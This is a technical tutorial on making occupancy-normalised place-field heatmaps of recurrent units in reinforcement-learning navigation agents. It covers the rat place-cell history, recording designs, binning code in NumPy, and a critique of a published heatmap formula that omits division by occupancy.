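# How to build occupancy-normalised place-field heatmaps from an agent's trajectories

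## What a place-field heatmap shows and where the method comes from

A place-field heatmap is a floor plan of an environment, coloured to show how active one neuron was at each place in it. Neuroscientists devised it for recordings from rats, and machine-learning researchers now use it for artificial neural networks that have learned to navigate simulated mazes. Both groups start with a record of where the animal or program was at each moment and a matching record of the neuron's activity. The heatmap groups these measurements by place, so it doesn't show the order in which they occurred.

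### Place cells and place fields

The rat neurons are in the hippocampus, a part of the brain needed for memory. In *The hippocampus as a spatial map*, O'Keefe and Dostrovsky (1971) used fine metal electrodes to record from 76 of these neurons in 23 rats. Each rat moved around on a raised platform measuring 24 by 36 centimetres. Twenty-one neurons fired with particular movements and 14 with arousal or attention, while the experimenters found no consistent trigger for 31. Eight fired only, or most strongly, when the rat was in one part of the platform and facing one way.

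That is weak evidence for the paper's proposal that the hippocampus supplies the rest of the brain with a spatial map. The clearest of the eight neurons fired only when an experimenter held the rat lightly in place. Burgess (2014), in *The 2014 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine*, explains that John O'Keefe believed the result anyway because the last seven neurons in the series were all of this kind, which suggested that the electrodes had only just reached the right spot.

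Better evidence came in 1976, when O'Keefe recorded from rats running between the arms of a three-armed maze and named the neurons place cells and their preferred locations place fields. O'Keefe (2007), in *Hippocampal Neurophysiology in the Behaving Animal*, lists the reasons for thinking that these cells responded to location and not to some sight or smell. Many kept firing in their place fields with the lights off. On the maze's broad arms, many fired equally well whichever way the rat faced. Swapping the food and water rewards at the ends of the arms made no difference.

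The size of a place field depends partly on where one draws its edge. With the edge at one spike per second, fields in a small cylindrical enclosure covered from 4% to 62% of the floor, with a median of 18%, according to 1987 figures quoted by O'Keefe. In enclosures of less than a square metre, a place cell rarely has more than one field; O'Keefe estimates that 5 to 10% of cells have two. But this seems to be true only of small enclosures. In *Ensemble Place Codes in Hippocampus*, Park, Dvorak and Fenton (2011) let rats forage in a box of 1.8 by 1.4 metres and found cells with several fields each. It is therefore safer to define a place field loosely, as a connected region where the cell is clearly more active than elsewhere, and to allow that a cell may have more than one.

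### From spikes to a rate map

The 1971 paper contains no map. To show what the clearest neuron responded to, the experimenters coaxed or pushed the rat counterclockwise through a series of lettered positions, stopped for a few seconds at each, and plotted the firing rate against time with the letters underneath. This works when a person chooses the stops, but not when the rat wanders freely and crosses some places twenty times and others once.

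Grieves (2023), in *Estimating neuronal firing density*, dates the first rate map to 1983 and credits the method to O'Keefe and then to Robert Muller, John Kubie and James Ranck in New York. Muller, Kubie and Ranck (1987), in *Spatial firing patterns of hippocampal complex-spike cells in a fixed environment*, tracked the rat with a television camera and a computer while they recorded single neurons, and confirmed that many of the neurons fired rapidly only in one limited part of the enclosure. The first reports of place cells were qualitative and met considerable scepticism, which, by O'Keefe's account, objective measurements like these gradually reduced.

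In the method O'Keefe describes, a small light on the rat's head lets an overhead camera follow its position. The experimenter divides the floor into squares and records how long the rat spent in each one and how many spikes (the brief electrical pulses by which neurons signal) the cell fired while the rat was there. Dividing the spikes by the time gives a firing rate for each square, and the square is coloured according to that rate. Most laboratories set the top of the colour scale to each cell's own peak rate, so a cell that fires little looks as vivid as one that fires a lot.

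Dividing by occupancy corrects for the rat spending more time in some places than in others, but the New York group also tried to make its coverage more even. Muller and Kubie (1987) describe the routine in *The Effects of Changes in the Environment on the Spatial Firing*. The enclosure was a plain grey cylinder, 76 centimetres across and 51 high, with a white card on the wall as its only deliberate landmark. In a standard 16-minute session, the rat chased food pellets that an experimenter threw in at random. This took the rat all over the floor and kept its behaviour much the same from one session to the next. O'Keefe describes the ideal task as one in which the animal spends equal time in every part of the environment.

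When Muller and Kubie turned the wall and its card by 90 degrees, the firing field also turned by about 90 degrees, and it did so again in 14 of 15 repetitions. They found this by comparing two maps of the same cell, which is still the main use of such maps.

### What a trained navigation agent is

An agent here is a program that moves through a simulated environment. At each time step, it receives an observation and uses an artificial neural network to pick an action. The network starts with random weights, so the agent moves haphazardly at first. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the weights to make actions that led to reward more likely. The resulting rule for choosing actions is the agent's policy.

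Liu and Borisyuk (2024), in *A Role of Environmental Complexity on Representation Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to find an invisible target in a square arena, 300 units on a side. The target is in the top right corner, at the end of a corridor. The agent sees along 12 lines of sight, each returning the distance and colour of the wall it hits, so an observation is a list of 36 numbers. At each time step, the agent can turn left or right by 0.2 radians, move forward 10 units, or stay put. Reaching the target earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Otherwise, the episode ends without reward after 200 time steps.

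The network consists of layers of 64 units. A unit is an artificial neuron that takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer, transforms it, and outputs a single number, its activation at that time step. One layer is recurrent, which means that its activations at one time step are part of its input at the next. These 64 activations, the recurrent state, are the agent's memory. The agent needs memory because a single view of some white walls isn't enough to determine where it is. Liu and Borisyuk made their heatmaps from this layer partly because it serves as memory and partly because it feeds both of the network's outputs, the choice of action and a running prediction of future reward. They saved copies of the network, called checkpoints, at 36 points in training to follow its learning.

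The network never receives the agent's coordinates, so if a unit is active only near the target, training produced that pattern. This is much of the reason for borrowing a method from rat experiments. Liu and Borisyuk name place cells as their inspiration, along with grid cells, a related type of neuron that fires at regularly spaced locations. Some of their units responded to particular parts of the maze, such as a corner, the corridor or the area around its entrance. Others gave noisy maps that are hard to interpret. The spatial patterns settled early in training, well before the agents had finished learning to use a shortcut through the corridor wall. Liu and Borisyuk conclude that a stable sense of location is necessary for basic navigation but not enough for more advanced navigation.

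Other researchers start from neuroscience. Lin, Yiu and Leibold (2025), in *Emergence of Spatial Representation in an Actor-Critic Agent with Hippocampus-Inspired Sequence Generator*, put a simplified model of the hippocampal circuit inside an agent that navigates a maze by sight. They used an agent to study the circuit as part of the whole loop of seeing and moving, which a model of the hippocampus on its own does not allow. Units in the model circuit developed compact place fields. A second agent had a conventional recurrent network and richer visual input. It also learned the maze, but its hidden units had diffuse maps that did not look like those of place cells, a difference that success rates alone would not have revealed.

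Only the measuring procedure carries over from rats to networks. A bright patch on a unit's map can be called a "place field" in the loose sense above, but it is not evidence that the unit works the way a hippocampal neuron does.

### What changes in the transfer

The largest change is in the quantity on the colour scale, which is spikes per second in a rate map and activation per time step in an activation map. Spikes are counted events, so the lowest possible rate in a square is zero, which means the cell was silent there. An activation is a continuous number that the unit outputs at every time step, whether or not anything of interest is happening, and in many layers it can be negative. Liu and Borisyuk used a standard type of recurrent layer, a GRU, whose activations lie between −1 and 1.

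Unlike a rate map, a heatmap of a unit's output can contain negative values, which affects how one reads it. Suppose a unit outputs about 0.1 over most of a maze and −0.6 in the corridor. Someone who looks for a bright patch, as with a place cell, will decide that this unit has no field, yet its output separates the corridor from everywhere else exactly as well as it would with the signs reversed. Later layers can use a signal below a unit's average as easily as one above it. When Liu and Borisyuk sorted their heatmaps into groups of similar shape, the groups came in pairs, one roughly the negative of the other, and units fell into the two halves of a pair about equally often.

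For that reason they rescaled each heatmap to have a mean of zero and a variance of one, with red for above-average activation and blue for below-average. Zero is the average across that unit's map, and the map no longer shows the absolute level of activation.

In the model circuit of Lin and colleagues, by contrast, neither the input units nor the units they drive can go negative, and the input units have a threshold so high that they are active only about 2.5% of the time. Maps of such units can be read much like rate maps. Whether a map can be read this way depends on the layer, so it is worth checking which kind of unit a published map shows before interpreting its colours.

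Position, by contrast, is easier to record for an agent than for a rat. A camera locates a light on the rat's head with some error, and in early work the camera's resolution usually set the size of the squares. Grieves simulated rats to test mapping methods, and imitated real tracking by adding random position errors of up to 8.5 centimetres and then smoothing the path. A simulator needs no tracking because it already stores the agent's coordinates and heading, which can be written to a file next to the activations from the same time step.

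Data are also cheap. Muller and Kubie needed about two weeks to train a rat to chase pellets, then surgery, then three to five days of recovery. They could run a session about once an hour, and only for a few hours a day, because a rat that had eaten enough would crouch by the wall and groom itself. Sometimes the electrical signal from the cell changed between sessions until they could no longer be sure it was the same cell. With a network one reloads the checkpoint and records every unit at once, as often as one likes, and because the copy is frozen it learns nothing in the meantime. Liu and Borisyuk ran 100 episodes at each of their 36 checkpoints, always from the same 50 starting positions and directions, with the shortcut once open and once closed. (Cheap does not have to mean plentiful. At no more than 200 time steps an episode, that is at most 20,000 time steps behind each map.)

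A rat in the cylinder went everywhere because food pellets might land anywhere. The experimenter loses those pellets when working with an agent that has learned to reach a goal. The agent goes to the goal, and once the experimenter has set the starting position, the policy determines the rest of the path. The paths also change as training proceeds. Late in training, Lin and colleagues' agent headed for the bottom right corner of its maze from wherever it started, and then went to the reward.

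### The four operations, and what the result estimates

Making an activation map from a recording takes four operations.

1. Binning: lay a grid over the environment and assign each time step to the grid cell, or bin, that the agent was in.
2. Division by occupancy: add up the unit's activation in each bin and divide by the bin's occupancy, the number of time steps the agent spent there.
3. Smoothing: replace the value in each bin with a weighted average of that bin and its neighbours, usually with weights that fall off with distance along a Gaussian (bell-shaped) curve.
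4. Minimum-visit cutoff: leave blank any bin that the agent visited too seldom for its average to mean much.

Published methods reorder or merge these operations. According to Grieves, most rat laboratories smooth the two sets of totals before dividing. Grieves compared six mapping methods and favoured this simple one for most purposes. Liu and Borisyuk combine the first three operations. For each point on a 30 by 30 grid, they average the unit's activation over all recorded time steps, giving more weight to steps when the agent was close to that point.

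Whichever route one takes, the map estimates the unit's mean activation given the agent's position. If *x*ₜ is the agent's position at time step *t* and *h*ₜ is the unit's activation, the value in bin *b* estimates E[*h*ₜ | *x*ₜ ∈ *b*], blurred a little by the smoothing. The map gives the activation to expect at a known position. Working back from activation to position is a separate problem, and Burgess recounts that solving it in rats required recordings from many place cells at once.

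The average in that expression is over the recorded trajectories, which are the sequences of positions and headings the agent went through. A unit in a recurrent layer responds to what the agent saw earlier as well as what it sees now, so two time steps in the same bin can have quite different activations. Liu and Borisyuk found that the activity of their agents' recurrent layer as a whole often differed between an agent on its way to the shortcut and one on its way to the long entrance, even at similar positions. An activation map combines both cases into one number per bin, which depends on how many time steps of each kind the recording contains. A map of the same unit in the same frozen network can therefore change when the agent takes different routes.

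## Recording the agent: which trajectories to use

The agent's routes affect the map, so the experimenter has to decide before recording where the agent will go. The agent can follow its own policy, every network can replay the same stored actions, or the experimenter can place the agent at each point of a grid. These designs can give different maps of the same unit. Some settings matter in all three, and a mistake in those settings can move a field or create a false one.

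### Settings that matter in every design

The network must stay the same throughout the recording, or the map will average over several slightly different networks. Switching off the weight updates isn't always enough. In the agent of Lin and colleagues, the signals entering the model circuit go through batch normalisation, which subtracts each signal's mean and divides by its spread, using running estimates of both. In training, each batch of data replaces 5% of these estimates, so after 14 batches the old values make up less than half of them. A unit in the circuit is active only if its normalised signal exceeds 2.43, so a small drift in the estimates can change where the unit is active. Most software libraries have an evaluation mode that keeps such estimates fixed.

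The next choice is which layer to record. Liu and Borisyuk (2023), in *Investigating Navigation Strategies in the Morris Water Maze through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, simulated a standard rodent test in which the animal swims around a pool of opaque water until it finds a hidden platform. They recorded the layer just after the recurrent one, on the branch that chooses actions, because its maps were the most visually compelling. In their later shortcut maze, they recorded the recurrent layer. Choosing a layer by how its maps look is reasonable for exploratory work, but the maps are then weak evidence of how common such patterns are in the whole network.

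It also helps to know what inputs the layer receives. In Lin and colleagues' agent, the layers after the model circuit receive ten depth readings directly, to help the agent avoid collisions, so a unit in those layers could be active near walls without any input from the model circuit.

It is easy to pair activations with the wrong positions. At time step *t*, the network receives an observation made at position *x*ₜ and produces the activation *h*ₜ and an action. The simulator then carries out the action, which moves the agent to *x*ₜ₊₁. The activation belongs with *x*ₜ, but a program that reads the position after the move will pair it with *x*ₜ₊₁.

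In the water maze, a forward move covers 10 units, and the maps have 30 grid points across 300 units, so the mistake shifts every sample from a forward move by one bin. If the agent always crosses a one-bin field heading east, the field appears one bin too far east. If it crosses equally often heading east and west, the map shows two fields, each half as strong, with an empty bin between them.

Three related errors are worth checking for:

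- Many simulators reset themselves as soon as the agent reaches the goal. A position read after that is the start of the next episode, so activations from just before the goal end up scattered over the starting positions.
- Training programs often store the recurrent state that went into the network at step *t*, which reflects observations only up to the previous step. The state to log is the one that comes out.
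- Lin and colleagues' agent repeats each action for eight frames of the simulation, which leaves several candidate positions for each activation. The right one is the position at the frame the network received.

### The first steps of an episode

A recurrent layer commonly starts an episode with all its activations at zero, and the effect of this blank start takes time to fade. In Lin and colleagues' model circuit, each input signal travels along a chain of 71 units, one unit per time step. It enters the first eight units at once, so if the chain starts empty, the last unit cannot become active until about 64 time steps into the episode. The trained agent took 1,065 frames on average to reach the goal, or about 133 time steps, so the last unit is silent for nearly half of an average episode, wherever the agent is.

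One remedy is to discard the early steps. Liu and Borisyuk let their water-maze agents' policy run for 5,000 time steps before collecting data for a different analysis, but they describe no such warm-up for their maps. Discarding early steps reduces coverage near the starting positions. For example, dropping the first 64 steps of each 133-step episode removes nearly half of every route.

Another remedy is to give the network a sensible starting state. *REMI* (Wang, Morris and colleagues, 2025) models the hippocampus and a neighbouring brain region with a recurrent network. It begins each training trajectory by setting many units to the responses appropriate to the starting location, with a random portion blanked out. *Shared Spatial Memory Through Predictive Coding* (Fang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) computes the starting state from the agent's initial position and heading.

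This avoids the blank start, but it also gives the network its position, so a field in the early steps may just reflect that supplied information persisting. A longer recording helps check for this. Wang and colleagues trained a version of their network on 5-second trajectories, and the regularly spaced fields of its grid units were still stable in 120-second trials.

### Random or greedy actions

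A policy assigns a probability to each available action. During a recording, the program can draw actions at random with those probabilities or always take the most probable one, which is called greedy selection.

In Liu and Borisyuk's shortcut maze, the choice of action is the only source of randomness after an episode starts. If the agent chose greedily, every run from the same start would therefore follow the same trajectory. Running 50 starts 20 times each would produce 1,000 episodes but only 50 different ones. The duplicates would raise the visit counts and make the map look better supported than it is.

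Greedy action selection can also leave an agent turning back and forth on the spot until time runs out, when sampling would soon have freed it. Sampling is usually the better default because agents like these sampled their actions during training. Greedy recordings make sense if the agent will act greedily in use. Either way, anyone publishing a map should say which rule produced it.

### Letting the agent follow its own policy

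The simplest design is to start the agent somewhere and let it run. For the water maze, Liu and Borisyuk saved 100 random starting positions and directions and reused them for every recording. They added another 116 starts along the edge of the arena, with the agent facing the centre each time. To get these, they took 30 evenly spaced points on each of the four walls and removed the duplicates at the corners, which gives one start for each border point of their 30 by 30 maps.

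The edge starts are useful because training episodes never began within 30 units of a wall, a strip that makes up 36% of the floor. But an agent that starts at the wall and faces inward may leave the strip immediately. Some edge bins could then contain little except first steps, when the recurrent layer is near its starting state and the agent is facing the centre. Discarding early steps would remove much of the coverage that these starts provide.

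In the shortcut maze, by contrast, every episode starts below the corridor that leads to the target, so all the samples from inside the corridor come from an agent that has just travelled there. Lin and colleagues likewise started every episode at least 5 units from the goal. In both cases, a unit that is active near the goal could be responding to the place or to the approach, and more episodes from the same kind of start won't separate the two.

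The experimenter also chooses the mix of conditions. Liu and Borisyuk left the shortcut open in exactly half of their recorded episodes, which makes agents comparable, although some of those agents had trained with it open in only 10%. Closing the shortcut puts a pink wall in view, so the split would change the map of a unit that responds to pink.

It is better to plan the size of a recording in time steps than in episodes, because episodes get shorter as the agent improves. In the water maze, 216 episodes that all ran to the 200-step limit would give 43,200 time steps, or 48 for each of the 900 grid points. If a trained agent needed 25 steps on average, the same number of episodes would give only 5,400, or 6 per point. The average of 25 is an assumption, but it is plausible because crossing the whole floor takes 30 forward moves. One episode in which the agent got stuck until the limit would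 then contribute as many time steps as eight successful ones.

Every activation in this design comes from a situation the agent really gets into, so it is the most direct way to find out what a unit does while the agent performs its task. But the map is blank where the agent doesn't go, and the agent's route can affect the rest of the map. Liu and Borisyuk found that the water-maze heatmaps clearly depended on the trajectories. Some of their agents mostly moved in circles, and the circles were visible in the maps.

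### Replaying prescribed trajectories

An agent's routes change as it learns, so its maps may change even if its units respond as they did before. For instance, between two of the checkpoints that Lin and colleagues examined, their agent learned to get around an obstacle and began to spend more time in one corner. Prescribed trajectories remove this difference by running every network through the same actions.

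Liu and Borisyuk adopted the method because one of their results had two possible explanations. They had found a difference in the recurrent layer between agents heading for the shortcut and agents heading for the long entrance, and it grew with training. The networks might have been getting better at encoding the planned route, or training might only have made the views on the two routes more different. A well-trained agent takes the long way only when the shortcut is closed, and then it can see the pink wall, whereas a less experienced agent sometimes takes the long way with the shortcut open.

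They copied the action history of one agent that used the shortcut about 60% of the time, then replayed those actions while recording every network. In 50 episodes with the shortcut open, such an agent takes it about 30 times and goes the long way round about 20 times, which provides plenty of data on both routes. The difference between the routes still grew with training, which supports the more interesting explanation. However, the gaps between agents trained with different shortcut frequencies shrank or vanished, so behaviour had probably accounted for some of the original result.

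Liu and Borisyuk used replay for this whole-layer measure, and drew their heatmaps from recordings of the agents' own policies. The same procedure works for maps:

1. Choose an agent to supply the actions. Save the starting position and heading of each episode, the condition of the environment and every action.
2. For each network, reset the simulator to the saved start and the recurrent state to its usual starting value.
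3. At each time step, give the network the current observation and log its activations. Ignore the action it chooses and carry out the saved one. If the network takes its previous action as an input, supply the saved action there too.
4. Check that the positions match those in the original recording. If the simulator has randomness of its own, they won't, and it is then necessary to fix its random seed or to save the original observations and feed those to each network.

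Every network then has the same occupancy in every bin, with the same headings in the same order, so any difference between two maps must come from the networks. Coverage depends on the agent that supplied the actions, and bins it missed are missing from every map.

However, replay can take a network somewhere its own policy never would. For example, if a network always uses an open shortcut, the saved actions might steer it past the opening and round to the long entrance. It may not have encountered a similar sequence of views since early in training, and its recurrent state may never arise under its own policy. Liu and Borisyuk noticed that controlling what the agent sees can weaken representations, and they warn that it could hide some entirely. They recommend also studying networks under their own policies. If a field appears under a network's own policy but disappears under replay, the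 route may have produced it, or the unit may respond to a situation that the replay left out.

The actions don't have to come from a trained agent. Wang and colleagues trained their network on simulated random wandering in a one-metre square. The simulated animal mostly moves at less than 10 centimetres per second, turns gradually, and steers away when it comes within 10 centimetres of a wall it is approaching. This covers the floor much more evenly than trips to a goal, and it gives the recurrent layer a continuous history. But the 10-centimetre margin along the walls makes up 36% of the floor, and because of the steering rule, few samples there will have the animal heading straight at the wall. Random wandering is also very different from anything an agent trained to reach a goal would do under its own policy.

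### Placing the agent at every location and heading

In a simulator, the experimenter can skip trajectories and place the agent, or just its camera, anywhere. For example, recording 24 views, 15 degrees apart, at each point of a 17 by 17 grid on a square floor gives 6,936 views from 289 locations. Every location has an occupancy of 24 and each heading occurs once per location, so neither uneven exploration nor a habitual direction of travel can produce a field.

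If the network has no recurrent layer, this is close to an ideal recording. The activations of an image-recognition network, for example, depend only on the current view, so the order of the views doesn't matter and the recording can leave out the path between them.

A recurrent layer needs a state from the previous time step, and placing the agent directly at a grid point doesn't supply a natural one. The experimenter can reset the state to zero before each view, but the map then shows how the unit responds at the first step of an episode. Holding the agent still for some time lets the state settle, but the settled state reflects a history of seeing only one view. Carrying the state over from the previous grid point is the worst option, because activations then depend on the order of the scan, and a scan from left to right can smear every field to the right.

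This matters most where different places look alike, as in the white-walled shortcut maze. A unit that uses memory to distinguish two similar corners may respond to both, or to neither, when the agent is placed directly in them. A flat map recorded by placing the agent is therefore poor evidence that the unit has no field in normal use.

Placement is more informative alongside a recording of the agent's own policy. If a field appears in both, the current view is probably enough to produce it. If it appears only when the agent follows its own policy, it depends on something that placement removed, such as memory, a preferred heading or the usual route. A compromise is to walk the agent to each grid point from several directions and keep only the last step of each walk. This takes more compute but gives even coverage and at least a short history.

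### Holding one variable still

Other variables sometimes change along with the agent's position. Fang and colleagues studied a network that receives the movements of an agent and its partner and predicts where both will be. If the two tend to move together, a unit that tracks the partner can appear to have a field for the agent's own position. The researchers therefore mapped the same units in four conditions: only the agent moving, only the partner moving, both moving and neither moving.

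Some units had clear fields when the agent moved and were almost inactive when only the partner did. Others did the reverse. A third group responded when either agent moved, often most strongly when both moved together. The three groups would have been much harder to tell apart if both agents had always been moving during the recording.

The method's weakness is that each recording covers only one position of whatever stands still. A unit that is active only when the agent is in one corner and the partner in another will be silent if the partner is stationary somewhere else. Repeating the recording with the partner in several places reduces the risk of missing such units.

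This method can't isolate every variable. Liu and Borisyuk also made separate heatmaps from their 50 open and 50 closed episodes, and used the difference to score how strongly each unit responded to the pink wall. But opening the shortcut both removes the wall and changes where the agent can go. Replay only partly solves this, because actions that lead through the open shortcut run into the wall when it is closed.

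### What to log at each time step

It is best to save the individual time steps as well as the finished maps, because you can't recover the steps from an average. For 20,000 time steps and 64 units, at four bytes per activation, the file is only about 5 megabytes, and the files for all 36 checkpoints of an agent in the shortcut maze would total less than 200 megabytes. The checkpoint, the layer, the rule for choosing actions and the condition of the environment need recording once per episode. The following need recording with the activations at every time step.

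| Quantity | Why it is needed |
| --- | --- |
| Position at the time of the observation | Determines the bin that the activation belongs to. |
| Heading | Allows separate maps for different directions of travel. |
| Speed, measured as distance actually moved | Distinguishes travelling from turning or standing still. The action alone isn't enough, because a forward move into a wall may go nowhere. |
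| Time since the start of the episode | Makes it possible to try several cutoffs for the early steps, and to check whether a unit follows elapsed time instead of place. |
| Episode number | Keeps neighbouring time steps together when splitting the data. They resemble one another too closely to count as independent samples. |
| Action | Makes later replay possible, and shows whether a unit is active during turns. |

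## Binning positions and dividing by occupancy

After the recording, the experimenter has a list of time steps, each with a position and one activation per unit. A few lines of code can turn this list into an unsmoothed map, and the most common serious mistake is dividing by the wrong number.

### The algorithm

1. Lay a grid of square bins, each with side *s*, over the environment, starting from its lower left corner.
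2. For each time step, find the agent's bin. The column number is the horizontal distance from that corner divided by *s* and rounded down, and the row number comes from the vertical distance in the same way.
3. Keep two running totals for each bin *b*. At each time step, add the unit's activation to *A*(*b*) and add 1 to the occupancy *n*(*b*) of the bin the agent is in.
4. After the last time step, compute *m*(*b*) = *A*(*b*)/*n*(*b*) for every bin with at least one visit. Leave the other bins blank, because zero may be an ordinary activation.

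In a 300-unit arena with a 30 by 30 grid, *s* is 10. An agent at (247, 36) is in column 24 and row 3, counting from zero. In Python, with the NumPy library for arrays, the whole procedure for a grid of `K` by `K` bins is:

```python
col = np.clip(np.floor((x - x0) / s).astype(int), 0, K - 1)
row = np.clip(np.floor((y - y0) / s).astype(int), 0, K - 1)
b = row * K + col
n = np.bincount(b, minlength=K * K)
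A = np.bincount(b, weights=activation, minlength=K * K)
m = np.full(K * K, np.nan)
m[n > 0] = A[n > 0] / n[n > 0]
heatmap = m.reshape(K, K)
```

Rounding down gives the same bins that Grieves defines for rate maps. Each bin includes its left and lower edges and excludes its right and upper edges, so no position belongs to two bins. An agent exactly on the far wall, at 300, would be in column 30, but the columns only run from 0 to 29, so the `clip` function moves that sample into the last column. It would also move a position far outside the arena into a bin at the edge, so it's worth checking for such positions first.

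Replacing the second `bincount` with the shorter line `A[b] += activation` gives wrong results when a bin appears several times in `b`, because NumPy keeps only the last addition for that bin.

Many plotting functions draw the first row of an array at the top, which turns this map upside down. A field at the target in the top right corner of the shortcut maze would appear in the bottom right. Plotting *n*(*b*) first, with the walls drawn in, makes the error easy to spot.

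An activation map is a mean per time step, so *n*(*b*) needs no conversion to seconds, as it would in a rate map.

It is best to save *A* and *n* as well as their ratio, because the combined map for two recordings of the same frozen network is the sum of their *A* totals divided by the sum of their *n* totals in each bin. Averaging the finished maps gives a different answer. If a bin has 20 steps with a mean of 0.2 in one recording and 2 steps with a mean of 1 in the other, the combined mean is 6/22, or 0.27, but the average of the two maps is 0.6.

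### Walls, grid worlds and corridors

A square bin can contain floor on both sides of a wall. In the shortcut maze of Liu and Borisyuk, the long wall runs 50 units below the top edge, at a height of 250. With 10-unit bins, the wall lies on the boundary between two rows. With 15-unit bins, the row from 240 to 255 contains 10 units of floor below the wall and 5 units of corridor above it.

Suppose a unit has an activation of 1 in the corridor and 0 below it. If the agent spends 30 steps in the corridor part of one of these bins and 10 in the part below, the map shows 0.75 there, or 0.25 if the numbers are reversed. The field appears to extend through the wall by an amount that depends on how long the agent spends on each side. Dividing by occupancy doesn't correct this because the activation total and the step count both combine the two sides.

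The easiest remedy is to choose a grid whose lines fall on the walls. Where the walls are slanted or irregularly spaced, the program can label each time step with the room or corridor the agent was in, then keep separate totals for each label within a bin. Labelling also handles an agent standing exactly on the line. If a simulator stops a blocked agent at a height of exactly 250, the rounding rule alone assigns it to the corridor even if it came from below.

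A grid world avoids these problems because the agent moves between discrete cells, each of which can serve as a bin. Wall cells have no occupancy and stay blank. If the network has no memory and the view from a cell depends only on the agent's heading, a unit has only one possible activation for each cell and heading, so repeat visits to a cell with the same heading add no information.

For a maze made of corridors, the program can bin positions in one dimension. It replaces each position with the nearest point on the corridor's centre line and uses the distance along that line to choose a bin. Steps 3 and 4 stay the same. Grieves notes that researchers proposed one-dimensional rate maps at around the same time as two-dimensional ones.

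Unrolling a corridor into segments along its length puts more data in each bin. A corridor 300 units long and 50 wide contains 150 bins measuring 10 by 10 units, so 600 time steps provide an average of 4 per bin. Dividing the same corridor into 30 segments raises the average to 20. However, the map no longer separates one side of the corridor from the other, so a unit that is active only along the left wall looks weakly active across the full width.

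Mazes with junctions need a separate run of bins for each arm. If the program stores the arms one after another, the end of one arm is next to the start of another in the array, even if they are far apart in the maze. Later smoothing has to stop at those joins. On a circular track, by contrast, the first and last bins are neighbours.

### A unit with constant activation

A unit whose activation is always 1 carries no information about place, which makes it a simple test of what dividing by occupancy does. In this example, the agent spends 60 of 100 time steps in the first of four bins, 25 in the second, 10 in the third and 5 in the fourth. The table shows this unit and two others over the same 100 steps. A summed map shows the total activation in each bin without dividing by occupancy. Here the totals are divided by 100, the length of the recording, which changes the scale but not the shape.

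| | Bin 1 | Bin 2 | Bin 3 | Bin 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Occupancy | 60 | 25 | 10 | 5 |
| **Activation always 1:** summed map | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Divided by occupancy | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Activation always −1:** summed map | −0.60 | −0.25 | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| Summed map, mean subtracted | −0.35 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Divided by occupancy | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| **Active in bin 4:** summed map | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
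| Divided by occupancy | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |

The first unit's summed map only shows where the agent spent its time, but it looks like a place field centred on bin 1 that fades with distance. The second unit is equally uninformative, but its activation is negative. Once we subtract the map's mean of −0.25, there is a false hole at bin 1, and the bins the agent rarely visited look the most active.

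The third unit has a real field, with an activation of 1 in bin 4 and 0.2 everywhere else. Its summed map is highest in bin 1, and bin 4 is no brighter than bin 2. Failing to divide by occupancy can therefore hide a real field as well as create a false one.

Writing *N* for the total number of time steps and *p*(*b*) = *n*(*b*)/*N* for the share of them spent in bin *b*, the summed map is

*A*(*b*)/*N* = *p*(*b*) × *m*(*b*).

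*m*(*b*) is the sum of the unit's average level *c* and its local departure from that level, *δ*(*b*), so the summed map is *c* × *p*(*b*) + *δ*(*b*) × *p*(*b*). The first term is the occupancy map scaled by *c*, and it is inverted if *c* is negative. The second term contains the real spatial pattern, but it is faint wherever the agent rarely went.

The mistake is therefore worse for artificial units than for place cells. A typical place cell is almost silent outside its field, so *c* and the first term are small. Many artificial units have an average activation well away from zero. A unit that varies between 0.4 and 0.6 over the whole environment has a first term several times larger than its second.

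### A published formula without the division

The water-maze paper by Liu and Borisyuk contains a formula of this kind. They use no bins with hard edges. They lay a grid of 30 by 30 points over the 300-unit arena, and every time step contributes to every grid point, with a weight that falls with distance:

*g*(*x*, *y*) = exp(−*d*(*x*, *y*)/20).

Here *d* is the straight-line distance between grid point *x* and the agent's position *y*. A step at the grid point itself has a weight of 1, and a step 20 units away has a weight of 0.37. The value at grid point *i* is

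*a*ᵢ = (1/*N*) Σⱼ *z*ⱼ *g*(*x*ᵢ, *y*ⱼ),

where *z*ⱼ is the unit's activation at time step *j* and *N* is the total number of time steps in all 216 episodes. Finally, they subtract the mean of the 900 grid values.

The formula divides by the same *N* at every grid point, so it does not correct for occupancy. If the unit's activation is always *c*, the formula reduces to *c* times the sum of the weights divided by *N*, which is a smoothed map of the agent's visits. Subtracting the mean shifts every value by the same amount and leaves the pattern unchanged.

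Suppose an agent spends its time evenly around a circle of radius 100 in the middle of the arena, and a unit's activation is always 1. At the centre, every step is at a distance of 100 and has a weight of exp(−5), so the value is 0.0067. At a point on the circle, the average weight is about 0.064. The unit therefore seems almost ten times as active on the circle as at its centre.

The problem would remain even if the agent explored the floor perfectly evenly. Visited positions would surround a grid point in the middle of the floor, but they would lie on only one side of a point on a wall and fill only a quarter of the area around a point in a corner. The constant unit would therefore score about 0.028 in the middle, 0.014 at a wall and 0.007 in a corner. Subtracting the mean would leave a broad field in the centre of its map. A unit with a constant negative activation would appear most active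 along the walls and could be mistaken for a boundary cell, a type of neuron that fires along the edges of an enclosure.

The missing division may be why circular routes showed up in the water-maze maps, which Liu and Borisyuk say "have clear dependence on the actual trajectories that the agents follow". They see the circling in two of their six example heatmaps. The formula would produce this effect in any unit whose average activation is well away from zero. But the units might also have responded to what the agents saw while circling, and we can't tell from the printed maps which explanation is right. One could check by recomputing the maps with the division, or by comparing each map with the agent's visit map. If most of an agent's units show the same ring, red in some and blue in others, the missing division is the more likely cause.

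The same equations produce the maps of heading, with 100 grid points around a circle of directions. Without dividing by occupancy, a unit with constant activation would appear tuned to whichever direction the agent faced most often. For a well-trained agent, that direction is probably between south and east, because the hidden platform is always in the south-east corner.

This criticism applies to the printed formula, which may not be what the program computed. In the 2024 journal version in *Neural Networks*, Liu and Borisyuk print the same formula and offer their data on request, but don't link to any code. Both versions describe the result as a weighted average, which normally means dividing by the sum of the weights. As printed, the heading maps would also use a distance scale of 20, but two headings are never more than π radians apart, so every weight would lie between 0.85 and 1. The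 program may well have used a different scale for headings, and it could have differed from the printed equations elsewhere. Any scores computed from the maps share this uncertainty.

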